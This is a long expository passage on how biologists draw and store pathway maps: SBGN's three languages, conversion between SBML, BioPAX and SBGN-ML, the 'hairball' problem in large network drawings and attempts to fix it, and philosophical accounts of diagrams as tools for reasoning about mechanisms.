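AF leaves out both the states and the reactions. Its main node represents an activity rather than a molecule. EGFR, for instance, binds a growth factor outside the cell and acts as a kinase inside it. Under the AF specification (Mi, Schreiber and colleagues, 2015), the mapmaker can draw these as two nodes or combine them as "EGF receptor activity". An arc means that one activity raises another, lowers it, is necessary for it, or affects it in an unknown way. The effect may be direct or pass through steps that the map doesn't show, and the mechanism may be unknown.

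In the example, the AF map is a chain of three activities joined by two arcs. U0126 has a negative influence on MEK, and MEK has a positive influence on ERK. A reader can multiply the signs to work out that adding U0126 should lower ERK's activity. The AF map directly shows the inhibition that a reader of the PD map had to deduce, but it does not show that MEK acts by phosphorylation, that ERK has two sites, or that U0126 works by binding.

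The designers thought AF was especially convenient for showing the effects of mutations, drugs and other disturbances, because the full mechanism may be unknown or irrelevant to the study. They also said an AF map should not exist on its own. PD and ER maps should accompany it where possible, and people should use the AF map only for viewing. Biologists often won't be able to follow this advice, because they need AF most for systems whose mechanisms they don't know.

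The developers of at least one database made a similar trade-off before SBGN was published. *SPIKE*, a paper about a database of signalling pathways, explains that they considered mechanisms less important than regulatory effects, and wanted a scheme simple enough for users to enter most of the data themselves. They called their scheme "entity-relationship", following Kitano's terminology, and did not distinguish between a protein's modified states. SBGN's ER keeps those states as variables, so SPIKE's scheme is probably closer to AF.

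### Why the designers kept three languages

The designers considered merging the three languages and decided against it. A single diagram would bring back the jumble, and they also argued that the meanings are too different to combine safely. An arrow that means "promotes" points to a process in PD, to a statement or another influence in ER, and to an activity in AF. If all three could appear on one map, a reader would have to identify what each arrow pointed to before knowing what the arrow meant.

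In *Translation of SBGN maps* (2013), Vogt, Czauderna and Schreiber describe the languages as three levels of abstraction of the same knowledge. This is a fair description of PD and AF in the ERK example, but ER doesn't fit neatly between them because it shows the mechanism without the sequence of events, and AF does the reverse. AF can also be more detailed than PD in one respect. Mi and colleagues give the example of a sodium channel, a protein that opens in response to voltage and lets ions through. AF can show the opening and the conducting as separate activities. Both come from a few amino acids in a particular three-dimensional arrangement, which neither PD nor ER can draw. The designers' own description of the languages as three projections of the same underlying information is therefore more accurate than three levels of abstraction.

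### Translating PD into AF

Since a PD map contains most of the information required for an AF map, software can automate much of the conversion from PD to AF. Vogt and colleagues published a method for this and built it into SBGN-ED, an SBGN map editor. The method is only semi-automatic because users differ in what they want to keep.

The program converts the nodes first. It keeps symbols that mean the same in both languages, such as cell compartments, and turns each pool of molecules into an activity. If several boxes have the same name but different states, like the four ERK boxes, the user can merge them into one activity and discard the states, much as neural network researchers group features into a supernode. Or the user can keep them separate and add the states to their names. Small molecules such as ATP often appear many times on a PD map, and the user can merge, number or delete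 the copies.

Next, the program replaces each process node with direct arcs between the nodes it connected. An enzyme that catalyses a reaction gets a positive influence on the product. Its effect on the starting material is less clear because the reaction uses that material up, so Vogt and colleagues recommend either a negative or an unknown influence. They usually translate catalysis as a positive influence, but point out that most reactions do not proceed under normal conditions without their enzyme, which would make "necessary stimulation" a reasonable choice.

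Finally, the program repairs anything that breaks AF's rules. For instance, if deleting nodes has left an AND with only one input, the program removes the AND and connects its two neighbours directly.

Four templates combine these choices for common purposes, and they produce quite different maps of the same chemistry. In the first two reactions of glycolysis, hexokinase converts glucose into glucose-6-phosphate, and an isomerase reversibly converts that into fructose-6-phosphate.

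- The "metabolite activities" template keeps only the chain of three sugars.
- "Simple enzyme activities" keeps only the enzymes, with an arc from hexokinase to the isomerase because one makes what the other uses.
- "Enzyme activities" shows each enzyme influencing the sugars. The isomerase has a positive influence on both of its sugars because its reaction runs in both directions.
- "Combined activities" keeps nearly everything and puts an AND where each process was.

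AF has no arc for "turns into", so the translation has to show even the chain of sugars as influences. This removes the distinction between "turns into" and "makes more active".

The ERK example shows where a person has to intervene in the translation. After the user fuses the four ERK boxes, ERK is both the starting material and the product of every phosphorylation. MEK therefore gets a positive influence on ERK as the product and, unless the user switches that option off, a negative or unknown influence on ERK as the starting material. U0126 is a bigger problem, because the published rules connect starting materials to products, and controlling molecules to both, but never add a negative influence between two molecules that bind each other. Applied mechanically, they would show U0126 and MEK both contributing to a complex, and somebody who knows that the complex is inactive would have to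 add the missing inhibition. Vogt and colleagues set the translation rules by hand for one of their own maps of the MAP kinase cascade.

Translating an AF map back into a PD map requires extra knowledge, because many PD maps lead to the same AF map. "MEK has a positive influence on ERK" fits a PD map in which MEK phosphorylates ERK at two sites in either order, at two sites with the threonine always first, or at only one site. It also fits a map in which MEK activates ERK just by binding it, or switches on the gene for ERK through several other proteins. A mapmaker has to go back to the experiments to choose among these. The statements in an ER map, however, still name the sites and the binding partners, which is how Sorokin and colleagues could count the 153 complexes.

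Vogt and colleagues dealt with the loss of information by keeping the PD map open beside the AF map. When a user selects a node or arc in one, the program highlights the corresponding parts of the other. Nodes keep their size, colour and position, and a fused node goes at the average position of the nodes it replaced. This helps a reader who knows the detailed map find things on the simple one.

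## The case for storing the model apart from its drawings

Vogt and colleagues' program computes a simple map from a detailed one. In Karp and Paley's approach, software draws every map from a stored model, a structured record of molecules and reactions that curators maintain. If a drawing is out of date or badly arranged, the software can redraw it. An error in the model is more serious because it appears in every drawing.

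Sauro, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to CURE*, make a recent case for this in a set of guidelines for biological models. They want modellers to publish an explicit representation, which contains the molecules, reactions and rates but none of the code that runs a simulation. Many authors still publish only a program or a set of equations, and Sauro and colleagues object that equations lose the structure of the network. Suppose that A turns into B at a rate of k times the concentration of A. The equations are

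dA/dt = −kA and dB/dt = kA

But the same equations also describe a cell that breaks A down and makes B from something else, at a rate that depends on A. A reader with only the equations cannot tell whether A becomes B, while a stored reaction records this directly.

### What each format stores

The Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML) is a format for models meant for simulation. According to *SBML Level 3* (Keating, Waltemath and colleagues, 2020), it began with a workshop in 1999, and its first official version came out in March 2001. An SBML file lists species (usually pools of identical molecules), the compartments that contain them, and the reactions that make, change or destroy them. A reaction can have a rate law, a formula for its speed, but curators can leave it out if they don't know the rate. *Promoting Coordinated Development of Community-Based Information Standards for Modeling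 in Biology* reports that more than 260 software systems supported SBML by 2015.

BioPAX (Biological Pathway Exchange) is a format for moving pathway knowledge between databases. *BioPAX in 2024* (Beust, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it expanded from covering metabolic pathways in 2002 to signalling and gene regulation in 2010. It stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "this reaction – produces – phosphorylated ERK". Software can search the triples but cannot simulate the pathways they describe, because BioPAX has no rate laws.

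SBGN-ML (2012) stores an SBGN drawing as a list of glyphs and arcs, each with a type and coordinates, so the network and its layout are in a single list. SBML keeps them separate, as Hoksza, Gawron and colleagues (2019) explain in *Closing the gap between formats for storing layout information in systems biology*. SBML's layout package (2013) adds positions to an existing model, and its render package (2017) adds shapes, colours and line styles. Each symbol in the layout refers to a species or reaction by its identifier, so a mapmaker can draw ATP in ten places although the model contains it once, or store several layouts of one model.

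### One phosphorylation in three formats

In one step of the earlier example, MEK adds a phosphate to ERK's threonine, which uses up ATP and leaves ADP.

An SBML version has five species: ERK, phosphorylated ERK, MEK, ATP and ADP. ERK and ATP are the reactants, phosphorylated ERK and ADP are the products, and MEK is a "modifier", SBML's term for something that affects a reaction without being a reactant or product. A simple rate law would be k × MEK × ERK, where the names stand for concentrations. If a drug ties up half the MEK, a simulator will halve the initial rate. The core format treats the two forms of ERK as separate species, so a curator has to connect them with annotations or with an extra SBML package for proteins that have several states.

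BioPAX stores the same event as two records. One is a biochemical reaction, with the starting materials on its "left" and the products on its "right". The other is a catalysis, with MEK as the "controller" of that reaction. Both forms of ERK point to a shared "entity reference", which stands for the protein in any state.

An SBGN-ML file contains a glyph for each of the five pools, a label for the phosphate, a process node and the arcs that join them. Software has to compare the names and types of two boxes to determine whether they show the same protein.

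| Fact | SBML core | BioPAX | SBGN-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERK and ATP become phosphorylated ERK and ADP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MEK catalyses the reaction | As a modifier, with its role in an annotation | Yes | Yes |
| Both forms of ERK are the same protein | Through annotations | Through a shared reference | Only through matching names |
| Rate law | Yes | No | No |
| Supporting articles | In annotations | Yes | In annotations |
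| Position on the page | Only with the layout package | No | Yes |

### Many drawings from one model

A stored model usually has too much detail to draw in full. For example, Beust and colleagues drew the BioPAX record for "Signaling by EGFR", an entry in the pathway database Reactome, as a graph. It had 323 nodes and 576 edges, even after they left out the citations, the cell locations and several other kinds of link. They then computed a second graph, with 16 nodes and 21 edges, that shows only the order of events. It joins two reactions if the database lists one as the next step after the other, and it reduces each sub-pathway to one node. Someone with a different question could compute a different graph from the same record.

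The stored graph includes links that do not represent biology. Every item in a BioPAX file links to a record of the database it came from, so any two molecules from the same database are at most two steps apart. A program that searches for the shortest route between two such proteins will find the meaningless route through that record unless somebody removes these links first.

Software also needs some biological rules to decide what it can hide. *SBGNViz* (Sari, Bahceci and colleagues, 2015) describes a viewer that draws BioPAX data as PD maps. If a user asks to see a protein, the viewer also shows every process the protein takes part in, along with everything each process consumes, produces or depends on. It shows complexes with all their members. Without these rules, hiding one starting material could make a reaction look like a different one. The rules keep the smaller map accurate but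 limit how much a reader can remove.

### How two maps agree on a molecule

Two maps may use different names for the same protein, such as "ERK2" and "MAPK1". A program can match them if both nodes have the same identifier from UniProt, a database of proteins. ChEBI has identifiers for small molecules, and the Gene Ontology has terms for biological processes, molecular functions and parts of the cell. The Systems Biology Ontology (SBO) has terms for the parts of a model, such as "simple chemical". Every SBGN symbol has an SBO term, so software can use the SBO terms in an SBML file to choose the right symbols.

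The MIRIAM guidelines (Minimum Information Required In the Annotation of Models) cover how modellers should attach such references. Golebiewski, Bader and colleagues (2024) report in *Specifications of standards in systems and synthetic biology* that both SBML and BioPAX use MIRIAM's standard form of identifier.

A shared UniProt identifier shows that two nodes represent the same protein, but not that they are in the same state, so a program has to compare their phosphates and cell locations separately. Some nodes have no UniProt entry. For example, Reactome's "Insulin-like growth factors" node stands for two proteins that can replace each other in a reaction. UniProt has an entry for each protein but none for the group.

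Beust and colleagues counted how many nodes have these links. In Reactome's own export, 28,027 protein records link to UniProt. More than 85% of protein records in Reactome, HumanCyc and PathBank do so, and roughly 70% or more of the small molecules in the databases they compared link to ChEBI. But Reactome's export spells the name "UniProt" and others spell it "uniprot", so a search for one spelling can miss the other. Büchel, Wrzodek and colleagues had complained about the same sort of inconsistency 12 years earlier, in *Qualitative translation of relations from BioPAX to SBML qual* (2012).

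Broken references seem to be rare where curators check models by hand. Smith, Malik-Sheriff and colleagues tested more than 208,000 references in a public collection of SBML models and found about 70 errors, or one in 3,000 (*Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository*, 2025). They checked only that each reference led to a real entry, so a reference to the wrong protein would have passed.

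Curators can attach evidence to an edge in much the same way, because each BioPAX interaction has its own identifier, to which they can link experimental evidence and the PubMed numbers of articles. The reaction and the catalysis are separate records, so a curator can cite one article for the phosphorylation of ERK and another for MEK's part in it. These records serve the same purpose as Kohn's numbered notes, in a form that a program can search, but a reader still has to open the article to check the claim.

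### What conversion loses

Beust and colleagues note that a fact may be missing from a converted file because the original database never contained it, the converter ignored it, or the new format has no place for it. They could not tell which reason applied to the files they downloaded from Pathway Commons, a service that collects pathways from many databases, because its website does not name the conversion tools.

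A format can lack a way to record a known fact, such as a relation whose underlying reaction is unknown. A BioPAX file can record that one protein affects another even when nobody knows the chemistry. SBML's core has only reactions, and Büchel and colleagues found that earlier converters either deleted such relations or turned them into false reactions. A newer SBML package called "qual" can store them as "transitions", which have a positive, negative, dual or unknown sign. Büchel and colleagues used it to convert the entire Pathway Interaction Database. Under their rules, MEK's catalysis becomes part of an ordinary reaction, and a protein's control over a gene becomes a transition.

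Translating pathways into another format sometimes loses little information. *PathMe* (Domingo-Fernández, Mubeen and colleagues, 2019) translated KEGG, Reactome and WikiPathways into a common language to compare them. Every type of relation had an equivalent except four from KEGG ("hidden compound", "state change", "dissociation" and "missing interaction"), which KEGG's curators seldom use.

Biologists know some parts of a pathway in chemical detail and others only as influences, and they often draw both on one map. SBGN forbids mixing its languages, so Hoksza and colleagues point out that somebody who converts such a map to SBGN-ML must either leave out some processes or produce a file that breaks SBGN's rules.

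Hoksza and colleagues also tested software on three networks from a map of Parkinson's disease, the smallest with 37 species and the largest with about 5,500. Only two of the diagram editors worked without major problems. Another editor, Vanted, read the positions in an SBML file correctly but drew every element as an ellipse and omitted the compartments. A plugin for the network program Cytoscape opened CellDesigner's files but discarded the layout. These faults were in 2019 software, and developers may have fixed some of them since. The paper also presented the team's own converter, part of a platform called MINERVA.

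One complaint about databases is that several store the reactions in an SBML file and the drawing in an SBGN-ML file, with no shared identifiers. To show simulation results on the drawing, somebody has to match the entries in the two files, which is easy to get wrong when one species in the model has several boxes on the map. Storing a model apart from its drawings therefore works well only if each symbol is linked to the part of the model it represents.

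A conversion can also add claims. *COVID19 Disease Map, a computational knowledge repository of virus–host interaction mechanisms* (2021) describes converting the project's CellDesigner diagrams into Boolean networks, in which each molecule is either on or off. The new files kept the references, annotations and layout. But a Boolean network needs a logical rule for each molecule, such as whether it requires both of its activators or just one, and the program had to infer these rules from the diagram's connections and annotations.

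Models kept in SBML transfer better between programs. Smith, Malik-Sheriff and colleagues ran 1,055 models in up to five simulators, and after they corrected many of the files and some of the simulators, 932 models (88%) gave the same results in at least two. An SBML file doesn't include instructions for running the experiment, so the team wrote a generic test for 579 entries that lacked usable ones. Agreement on that test shows that different programs interpret a model in the same way, but not that the model reproduces the published figures.

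### The knowledge in a layout

The main objection to treating drawings as disposable is that a good layout contains knowledge of its own. The backbone of Nicholson's chart and the visible gap in KEGG's lysine pathway depended on where the mapmakers placed things. Hoksza and colleagues, who favour SBML, agree that curators may choose a layout to emphasise particular pathways, and that automatic layout still has many problems. A BioPAX file, or an SBML file without the layout package, contains none of these layout choices.

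With SBML's layout package, a curator can save one arrangement that emphasises signalling and another that emphasises metabolism, both linked to the same model. The layout records coordinates but not the reasons for them. If a mapmaker put a pathway in the centre because many others join it, the next curator, with 50 new enzymes to add, has to guess which parts of the arrangement matter. The mapmaker could explain the choice in a written note, which SBML allows on any element.

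Many tools do not store layouts in the standard way, even though the standard formats have changed little. The overview by Golebiewski and colleagues lists the layout and render packages at version 1 and SBGN-ML at version 0.3. In *Systems biology graphical notation markup language (SBGNML) version 0.3*, Bergmann, Czauderna and colleagues describe that 2020 release as adding colours, annotations and submaps. Heydarabadipour, Smith and colleagues (2025) report in *SBMLNetwork* that current tools often save drawings in their own formats, separately from the model. Their software library generates the standard layout and render data automatically. *Antimony 3* (2026) describes new support for both packages in a human-readable language for writing SBML models, but still lists the lack of a widely accepted visualisation standard as a problem. Use of BioPAX is also "very limited", according to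 Beust and colleagues, who blame its complexity and a shortage of easy tools.

Sauro and colleagues recommend that modellers provide a clear diagram, preferably stored with the layout and render packages, but they leave it out of their baseline requirements. They also rank six levels of understanding a model: its purpose, its components, their interactions, the mathematics, a way to run it, and a theory that explains its behaviour. For the sixth level, they acknowledge that no existing ontology can adequately describe how a system operates. Their example is a system of two components whose concentrations oscillate, which a biologist would explain with ideas such as negative feedback. An SBML file can contain every reaction in the feedback loop without any statement that the loop causes the oscillation.

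## The case that giant maps record knowledge without giving understanding

### Lander's argument

Arthur Lander, a biologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in a 2010 opinion article that biologists were collecting connections faster than they were making sense of them. He considered the hairball the icon of systems biology, the study of how molecules behave together, as the DNA double helix had been for molecular biology. His example was a drawing of the binding interactions among human proteins. Such drawings, he remarked, often have too many edges for a screen or printer to show clearly.

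Lander thought that gathering more nodes and edges was just faster molecular biology. Systems biology starts when researchers ask how the whole network behaves, which usually depends more on quantities than on the list of parts.

Lander then described another hairball, whose nodes are bodies of knowledge. The cell cycle and the daily cycle of sleep and waking are both oscillators that run by themselves but respond to outside signals, so a biologist can connect them. If oscillation can happen across space as well as time, then zebra stripes and the patterns on seashells belong in the same group. None of these things causes another, but noticing the likeness is still satisfying, and Lander called that satisfaction understanding. A student who answers a question by looking it up on a phone has knowledge but lacks this understanding.

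Models supply these connections. Suppose that shutting down any one of a set of genes stops cells from splicing RNA (cutting pieces out of it and rejoining the rest). Suppose also that the proteins made from those genes stick together in one large complex. A biologist who calls the complex a "splicing machine" has replaced two messy sets of results with one simple idea. Many models could fit the same results, and Lander wanted biologists to choose the one that best connects those results to other knowledge. He therefore objected to judging models mainly by their predictions.

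The distinction between knowledge and understanding is sound. A complete record of a system's reactions, such as an SBML file that includes a feedback loop, may not explain why the system oscillates. But a record that explains nothing can still supply the material for an explanation, since nobody could have proposed the splicing machine without both sets of results.

Lander only asserts other parts of his argument. Satisfaction is a poor sign of understanding because a wrong connection can feel just as good. He partly admits this when he says that experienced scientists distrust the urge to tidy up messy facts. He attacks prediction as a test of understanding with an old joke, in which a frog without legs ignores an order to jump, as one would predict if frogs heard with their legs. The joke shows that a prediction is worth little if rival theories make it too. We can still distinguish understanding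 from the feeling of it by testing a prediction that the rivals don't share, such as what a cell will do after losing one protein.

Lander also gave no evidence that people learn less from a hairball than from a simpler drawing. He mainly criticized the collection of data without models.

### Why large networks turn into hairballs

Some molecules, such as water and ATP, take part in a huge number of reactions. ATP carries energy to reactions all over the cell, and on an ordinary drawing each of those reactions needs a line to the same small ATP box, wherever the reaction is drawn.

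Crossings are also unavoidable in many large networks. Wu, Nöllenburg and colleagues (2019), in *Metabopolis*, worked with a network of human metabolism that has 12,503 nodes (5,063 compounds and 7,440 reactions) and 31,540 edges. That is only about 2.5 edges per node, but it is still too many for a drawing without crossings. Each edge joins a compound to a reaction, so any closed loop has at least four edges. In a drawing without crossings, every region of the page would therefore have at least four edges around it, and each edge can border at most two regions. Combining this with Euler's formula for such drawings (nodes − edges + regions = 2) gives

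edges ≤ 2 × nodes − 4

For 12,503 nodes, the limit for a drawing without crossings is 25,002 edges. The network has 6,538 more edges than that, so any drawing of it must have at least 6,538 crossings, if no connection was counted twice. In *Community-driven roadmap for integrated disease maps*, Ostaszewski, Gebel and colleagues (2018) accept that some crossings will remain and suggest borrowing the conventions electrical engineers use for crossed wires.

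The layout is also a problem. Many hairballs come from "force-directed" programs, which pull connected nodes together, push all nodes apart, and stop when the forces balance. In *Hive Plots*, Krzywinski (2010) complained that the result has no meaningful coordinates. He drew one set of human protein interactions with several layout methods and got pictures that look like different networks. The full set, with 6,726 interactions, had been published with a warning that a banding pattern in the figure came from the layout algorithm.

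Position carries some information in these drawings, since connected nodes tend to end up close together. But Peixoto (2024), in *Untangling the hairball using statistical inference*, showed how little a reader can rely on this. He generated a network of 200 white and 200 black nodes in which every edge joins a white node to a black one. The layout program mixed the two colours together and hid the pattern completely.

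### Showing less at once

One way to address the hairball problem is to draw less of the network. NetworkAnalyst, a web program for studying gene activity, starts from a list of genes the user cares about, called seeds. In *NetworkAnalyst 3.0*, Zhou, Soufan and colleagues (2019) explain that the program normally draws the seeds with everything that interacts with them directly. If that network is too large, the user can keep only the interactions among the seeds, but many seeds may then have no connections at all. As a compromise, the program can look for a minimal network that keeps the seeds connected.

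Suppose seeds A and B both bind X and Y but not each other. If the program shows only seeds, A and B look unrelated. The minimal network needs only one of X and Y to connect them, so it may leave out Y, and a reader could conclude that X is the only link. Pruning an attribution graph carries a similar risk. Zhou and colleagues also offer a three-dimensional view but concede that it may still be a hairball.

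Another solution is to draw ATP many times, near the reactions that use it. When Wu and colleagues duplicated common molecules in their network of human metabolism, the network grew to 22,860 nodes and 42,007 edges. The limit for that many nodes is at least 45,716 edges, so the number of edges alone no longer makes crossings inevitable. But duplication scatters ATP's reactions across the map, and Kohn and Aladjem raised much the same objection to process diagrams. Readers can also easily forget that the copies stand for a shared supply, and that a reaction in one corner of the map can use up ATP that a reaction in another corner needs.

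Disease maps combine duplication with zooming. A disease map is a large diagram, compiled by curators from the literature, of the molecular events behind one disease. In *Systems medicine disease maps*, Mazein, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2018) compare maps of Alzheimer's disease (1,538 nodes), Parkinson's disease (5,073) and cancer (5,975). Readers can browse the Parkinson's and cancer maps with software built on Google Maps. Ostaszewski and colleagues propose that the widest view should show the affected organ or tissue, with cell types at the next level and molecules below that. Mazein and colleagues would like to link many small maps instead of extending single ones, because small maps are easier to read, update and reuse.

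Nesting suits parts that are nearly separate, but many pathways are not. A reader looking at one submap may miss an important connection to another. Ostaszewski and colleagues acknowledge that both copies and submaps make a map harder to search and explore. Wu and colleagues warn that opening an abstract node to find a particular label can take longer than finding it on a single layout that shows everything.

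### Drawing nodes as lines

Longabaugh (2012), in *Combing the hairball with BioFabric*, attributed the tangle in network drawings to drawing nodes as dots. All of a dot's edges have to meet at one point, so each new edge makes the existing ones harder to see. His program, BioFabric, draws each node as a horizontal line in its own row and each edge as a vertical line in its own column. If A, B and C are in rows 1, 2 and 3, an edge from A to C crosses B's line, but small squares at its two ends show that it joins only A and C. Edges never overlap, and adding one only makes the picture wider.

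The width soon becomes a problem. Longabaugh used BioFabric on a network of gene activity in brain tumours with more than 5,000 nodes and about a million edges, and conceded that a view of the whole network shows little. The edges of one node can also be far apart along its line. The "shadow links" option draws every edge twice so that each node has all its edges in one place, but this doubles the width. He also admitted that BioFabric is less suitable for signalling and metabolic pathways, where symbols carry a lot of information, and that it can make paths through a network harder to see.

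The first quantitative test came 12 years later. In *Exploring the Design Space of BioFabric Visualization for Multivariate Network Analysis*, Fuchs, Dennig and colleagues (2024) had 28 students each use either BioFabric or an adjacency matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every node and a mark wherever an edge joins two of them. The networks were artificial groups of 20, 50 or 80 friends, and each friendship had four attributes, such as its length in years. The students could not use interactive highlighting. The scores below are correct selections minus wrong ones.

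| Task | BioFabric | Adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Select all the friends of one person | 92.3% | 97.6% |
| Find the friend with the second-highest value of an attribute | 90.5% | 92.1% |
| Select the friends for whom one attribute is higher than another | 79.9% | 92.0% |

The difference on the middle task was not statistically significant. On the other two, BioFabric users were less accurate and took about twice as long. Their accuracy also fell sharply between 50 and 80 nodes, so Fuchs and colleagues could not confirm that BioFabric works better for large networks.

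This is a fairly weak test of the original idea. The study didn't include an ordinary drawing with dots and lines, so it doesn't show whether BioFabric is better than a hairball. Every picture had to fit the same screen space, which squeezed the lines together, whereas Longabaugh expected readers to scroll through a wide picture. A network of 80 nodes is also much smaller than a disease map.

A newer version of BioFabric replaces common patterns with symbols, such as a square for a group whose members all connect to one another. *Motif Simplification for BioFabric Network Visualizations* (Fuchs, Dunne and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which the symbols made readers faster and more confident without making them less accurate. *Unfolding Ordered Matrices into BioFabric Motifs* (Wulms, Meulemans and Speckmann, 2026) presents an automated search for such patterns in networks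 of up to 250 nodes. Its square has a hole that grows with the number of missing edges, so a reader can see that a group is incomplete, but not which members lack a connection.

### Giving position a meaning

Hive plots still draw nodes as dots but position them by rule. Krzywinski used them to compare gene regulation in *E. coli* with the Linux operating system. In the Linux network, the nodes are functions (pieces of program code) and an edge means that one function calls another. Each node goes on one of three straight axes, depending on whether it has only outgoing edges (a "regulator"), only incoming edges (a "workhorse") or both (a "manager"). Its position along the axis depends on how many edges it has.

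The plots show that *E. coli* has many workhorses and very few connections from regulators to managers. Linux has many regulators and managers, and a few workhorses that many other functions call. In conventional drawings of the same networks, the only visible difference is their size.

This is close to what Lander wanted, because a simple description connects knowledge of bacteria with knowledge of software. But readers learn little from it about what any particular gene does. The plot also hides edges between two managers unless the mapmaker adds a second copy of the manager axis. Krzywinski supported the method with examples like this one and did not test it on readers.

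Metabopolis, a program by Wu and colleagues, keeps the individual molecules and arranges them like a city. It gives each category of reactions, such as glycolysis, its own rectangle, and the user can choose which categories should be neighbours. The program divides the rectangles into blocks, draws a small network in each block with horizontal and vertical lines, and routes longer connections along the "streets" between blocks, limiting how many lines can share a street. With this layout, long connections take detours, and a reader has to learn how the program splits them up.

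The program takes a few hours to lay out human metabolism, while five biochemistry undergraduates needed more than 20 months to map it by hand. Wu and colleagues evaluated their layout by interviewing six experts, one of them a co-author, and did not measure anyone's performance. The experts were interested but agreed that hand-adjusted maps still looked better. For example, a person would draw the citric acid cycle as a circle.

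Peixoto thinks most people analyze networks in the wrong order. They draw a network, notice clumps, and then look for an explanation, although people easily see patterns that mean nothing. He would first use a statistical method to infer which groups the data support, and then add a force to the layout program that pulls the members of each group together. When the program is given the groups in his black-and-white network, it separates them. For networks with directed edges, another force can sort the nodes from top to bottom by rank, as he does with a food web from a lake in Wisconsin.

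A reader of such a drawing cannot treat the gaps between groups as evidence, because the program put them there. The evidence is in the statistical model, which the reader may never see, and Peixoto grants that a different model might reveal other aspects of the data. Clearly drawn groups do seem to help readers, though people can read a wrong group just as easily as a correct one. Saket, Simonetto and colleagues (2014), in *Node, Node-Link, and Node-Link-Group Diagrams*, ran a controlled experiment with nine tasks. People did best on questions about groups when the drawings showed both edges and groups, and adding these did not make them slower or less accurate on questions about nodes.

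### A reference to consult

A giant map can also be useful without being readable as a whole, much as a dictionary is useful to people who never read it from cover to cover. Ostaszewski and colleagues describe disease maps as a possible compendium of knowledge, and Mazein and colleagues want each one to become a trusted reference for its disease. On this view, a hairball is a failure only if someone prints the whole network as a figure and expects it to explain something. Krzywinski similarly distinguishes exploring data, where an expert may want to see everything, from communicating a finding, which requires as few visual elements as possible.

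This defence largely accepts Lander's point, since a reference work records knowledge for others to use in explanations. It also means people should judge a map by whether they can find the right entry, whether the entry is correct, and whether they can check its sources. Disease maps have some strengths by these criteria. The Parkinson's map has 1,307 references and the cancer map 2,919, and Mazein and colleagues want 5 to 20 specialists to contribute to each map.

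However, a search box is probably better than any drawing for finding an entry. Filipa Sousa, a Metabopolis co-author and one of the six experts who assessed it, said that readers unfamiliar with the names of metabolites would find a visual search impractical compared with a search by name. The defence is therefore a stronger argument for the curated database than for the giant picture. Once readers have found a molecule, a picture can help them see what surrounds it, but a drawing of that small neighbourhood may be enough.

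Disease map makers want their maps to be more than reference works. Mazein and colleagues call a disease map a conceptual model of the disease and say that maps help people understand what they chart. The plan by Ostaszewski and colleagues ultimately aims to produce testable hypotheses and support doctors' decisions. They say these goals depend on mathematical models that a computer can run, and the maps usually lack the reaction rates that a quantitative model requires.

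## The case that diagrams are tools for reasoning about a mechanism

Lander distinguished knowledge from understanding but did not study how biologists get from one to the other. Several philosophers of science have studied this through the figures in biologists' papers and, in two cases, unpublished drafts of those figures. They argue that biologists do part of their thinking by drawing, so a diagram can be useful to its maker before anyone else sees it.

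### Mechanistic explanation

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) and Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) proposed that biologists explain things by looking for mechanisms. Biologists seldom explain things by deriving them from laws, though for much of the twentieth century philosophers of science thought this was mainly how scientists did it. Glennan (2025), in *On Mechanisms, Pathways, and their Models*, defines a mechanism broadly, in a way meant to cover what such accounts share, as a set of parts that act and interact in an organised way to bring about some phenomenon.

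One of Machamer, Darden and Craver's examples is a signal between two nerve cells. An electrical pulse reaches the end of the first cell, which releases a chemical from small sacs. The chemical drifts across a gap and binds to receptors on the second cell, which changes that cell's voltage. To explain the signal, a biologist has to know the parts and also what each one does, where, and in what order. Some parts, such as the channels that let charged atoms into a cell, have mechanisms of their own.

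Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Diagrams as Vehicles for Scientific Reasoning* divides the biologist's work into two tasks. The first is to break a mechanism down into its parts and what they do (their "operations"). The second is to put these back together and check that they would produce the phenomenon. A pathway database helps mostly with the first task, and Lander complained, roughly, that biologists had neglected the second.

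### Why a drawing might help someone think

Sheredos, Burnston and colleagues (2012), in *Why do biologists use so many diagrams?*, accept that diagrams are good for communication but find them more impressive as tools for reasoning. Some of the evidence comes from psychology experiments, which Bechtel reviews in *Diagrammatic Reasoning*.

In one experiment, Zhang had people play a game against a computer. The players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The game is logically identical to noughts and crosses, because writing the numbers in three rows (4 9 2, then 3 5 7, then 8 1 6) puts every winning set of three on a straight line. The computer moved first and never lost, so the best a person could do was tie. People took much longer to learn how to tie when they played with numbers than when they played on a noughts and crosses board.

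Another experiment, by Chambers and Reisberg, used a drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. People saw it just long enough to notice one of the animals. Nobody could find the other animal in their mental image, even with hints, but everyone found it after drawing the image on paper.

These experiments make it plausible that people could work out different things from a stored list of reactions and a drawing of them, even if both contain the same facts. But the tasks were small. In other studies that Bechtel describes, pencil and paper did not make people's designs more creative, and drawing helped design students much more than people without training. Reasoning with diagrams may therefore be partly a learned skill.

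### The fruit-fly clock in three kinds of diagram

Bechtel and Abrahamsen's main example is the circadian clock, which keeps an organism on a cycle of about 24 hours even in constant darkness. They sort the diagrams in circadian research into three kinds, by what each helps a biologist work out.

A phenomenon diagram shows the pattern that needs explaining. In an actogram, for example, each row covers a stretch of time, usually two days, and each mark shows when an animal moved. If a mouse kept in darkness becomes active a little earlier every day, the marks shift further left in each row, and a reader can see at once that the mouse's internal day is shorter than 24 hours.

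The format of such a diagram affects how easily readers can reason from it. In 1958, Hastings and Sweeney plotted how a pulse of light shifts the clock of a glowing sea microbe, but readers had to find each shift by measuring the distance between a curve and a set of vertical lines. Two years later, DeCoursey gave the shift its own axis in a study of flying squirrels. Her graph makes it easy to see that light early in the night delays the animals' activity, light late in the night brings it forward, and light during their usual day has no effect. Readers can then easily guess why, since an animal that sees light at night probably has its clock set wrong.

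An explanatory relations diagram connects the phenomenon to a possible part of the mechanism, or one part to another. In 1971, Konopka and Benzer bred fruit flies with mutations in a single gene, which they named *period*. Their graphs show that some mutants had no daily rhythm, while others had days of about 19 or 28 hours. In 1990, Hardin, Hall and Rosbash measured the gene's RNA in the heads of flies killed each hour. The amount rose and fell daily, peaking early in the short-day mutants and late in the long-day ones. These graphs suggest that the gene is part of the fly's daily clock, but they don't show how the clock works. *Between Phenomenon and Mechanism* describes this as an intermediate stage of reasoning, in which researchers establish precise quantitative relationships without yet proposing the operations that link them.

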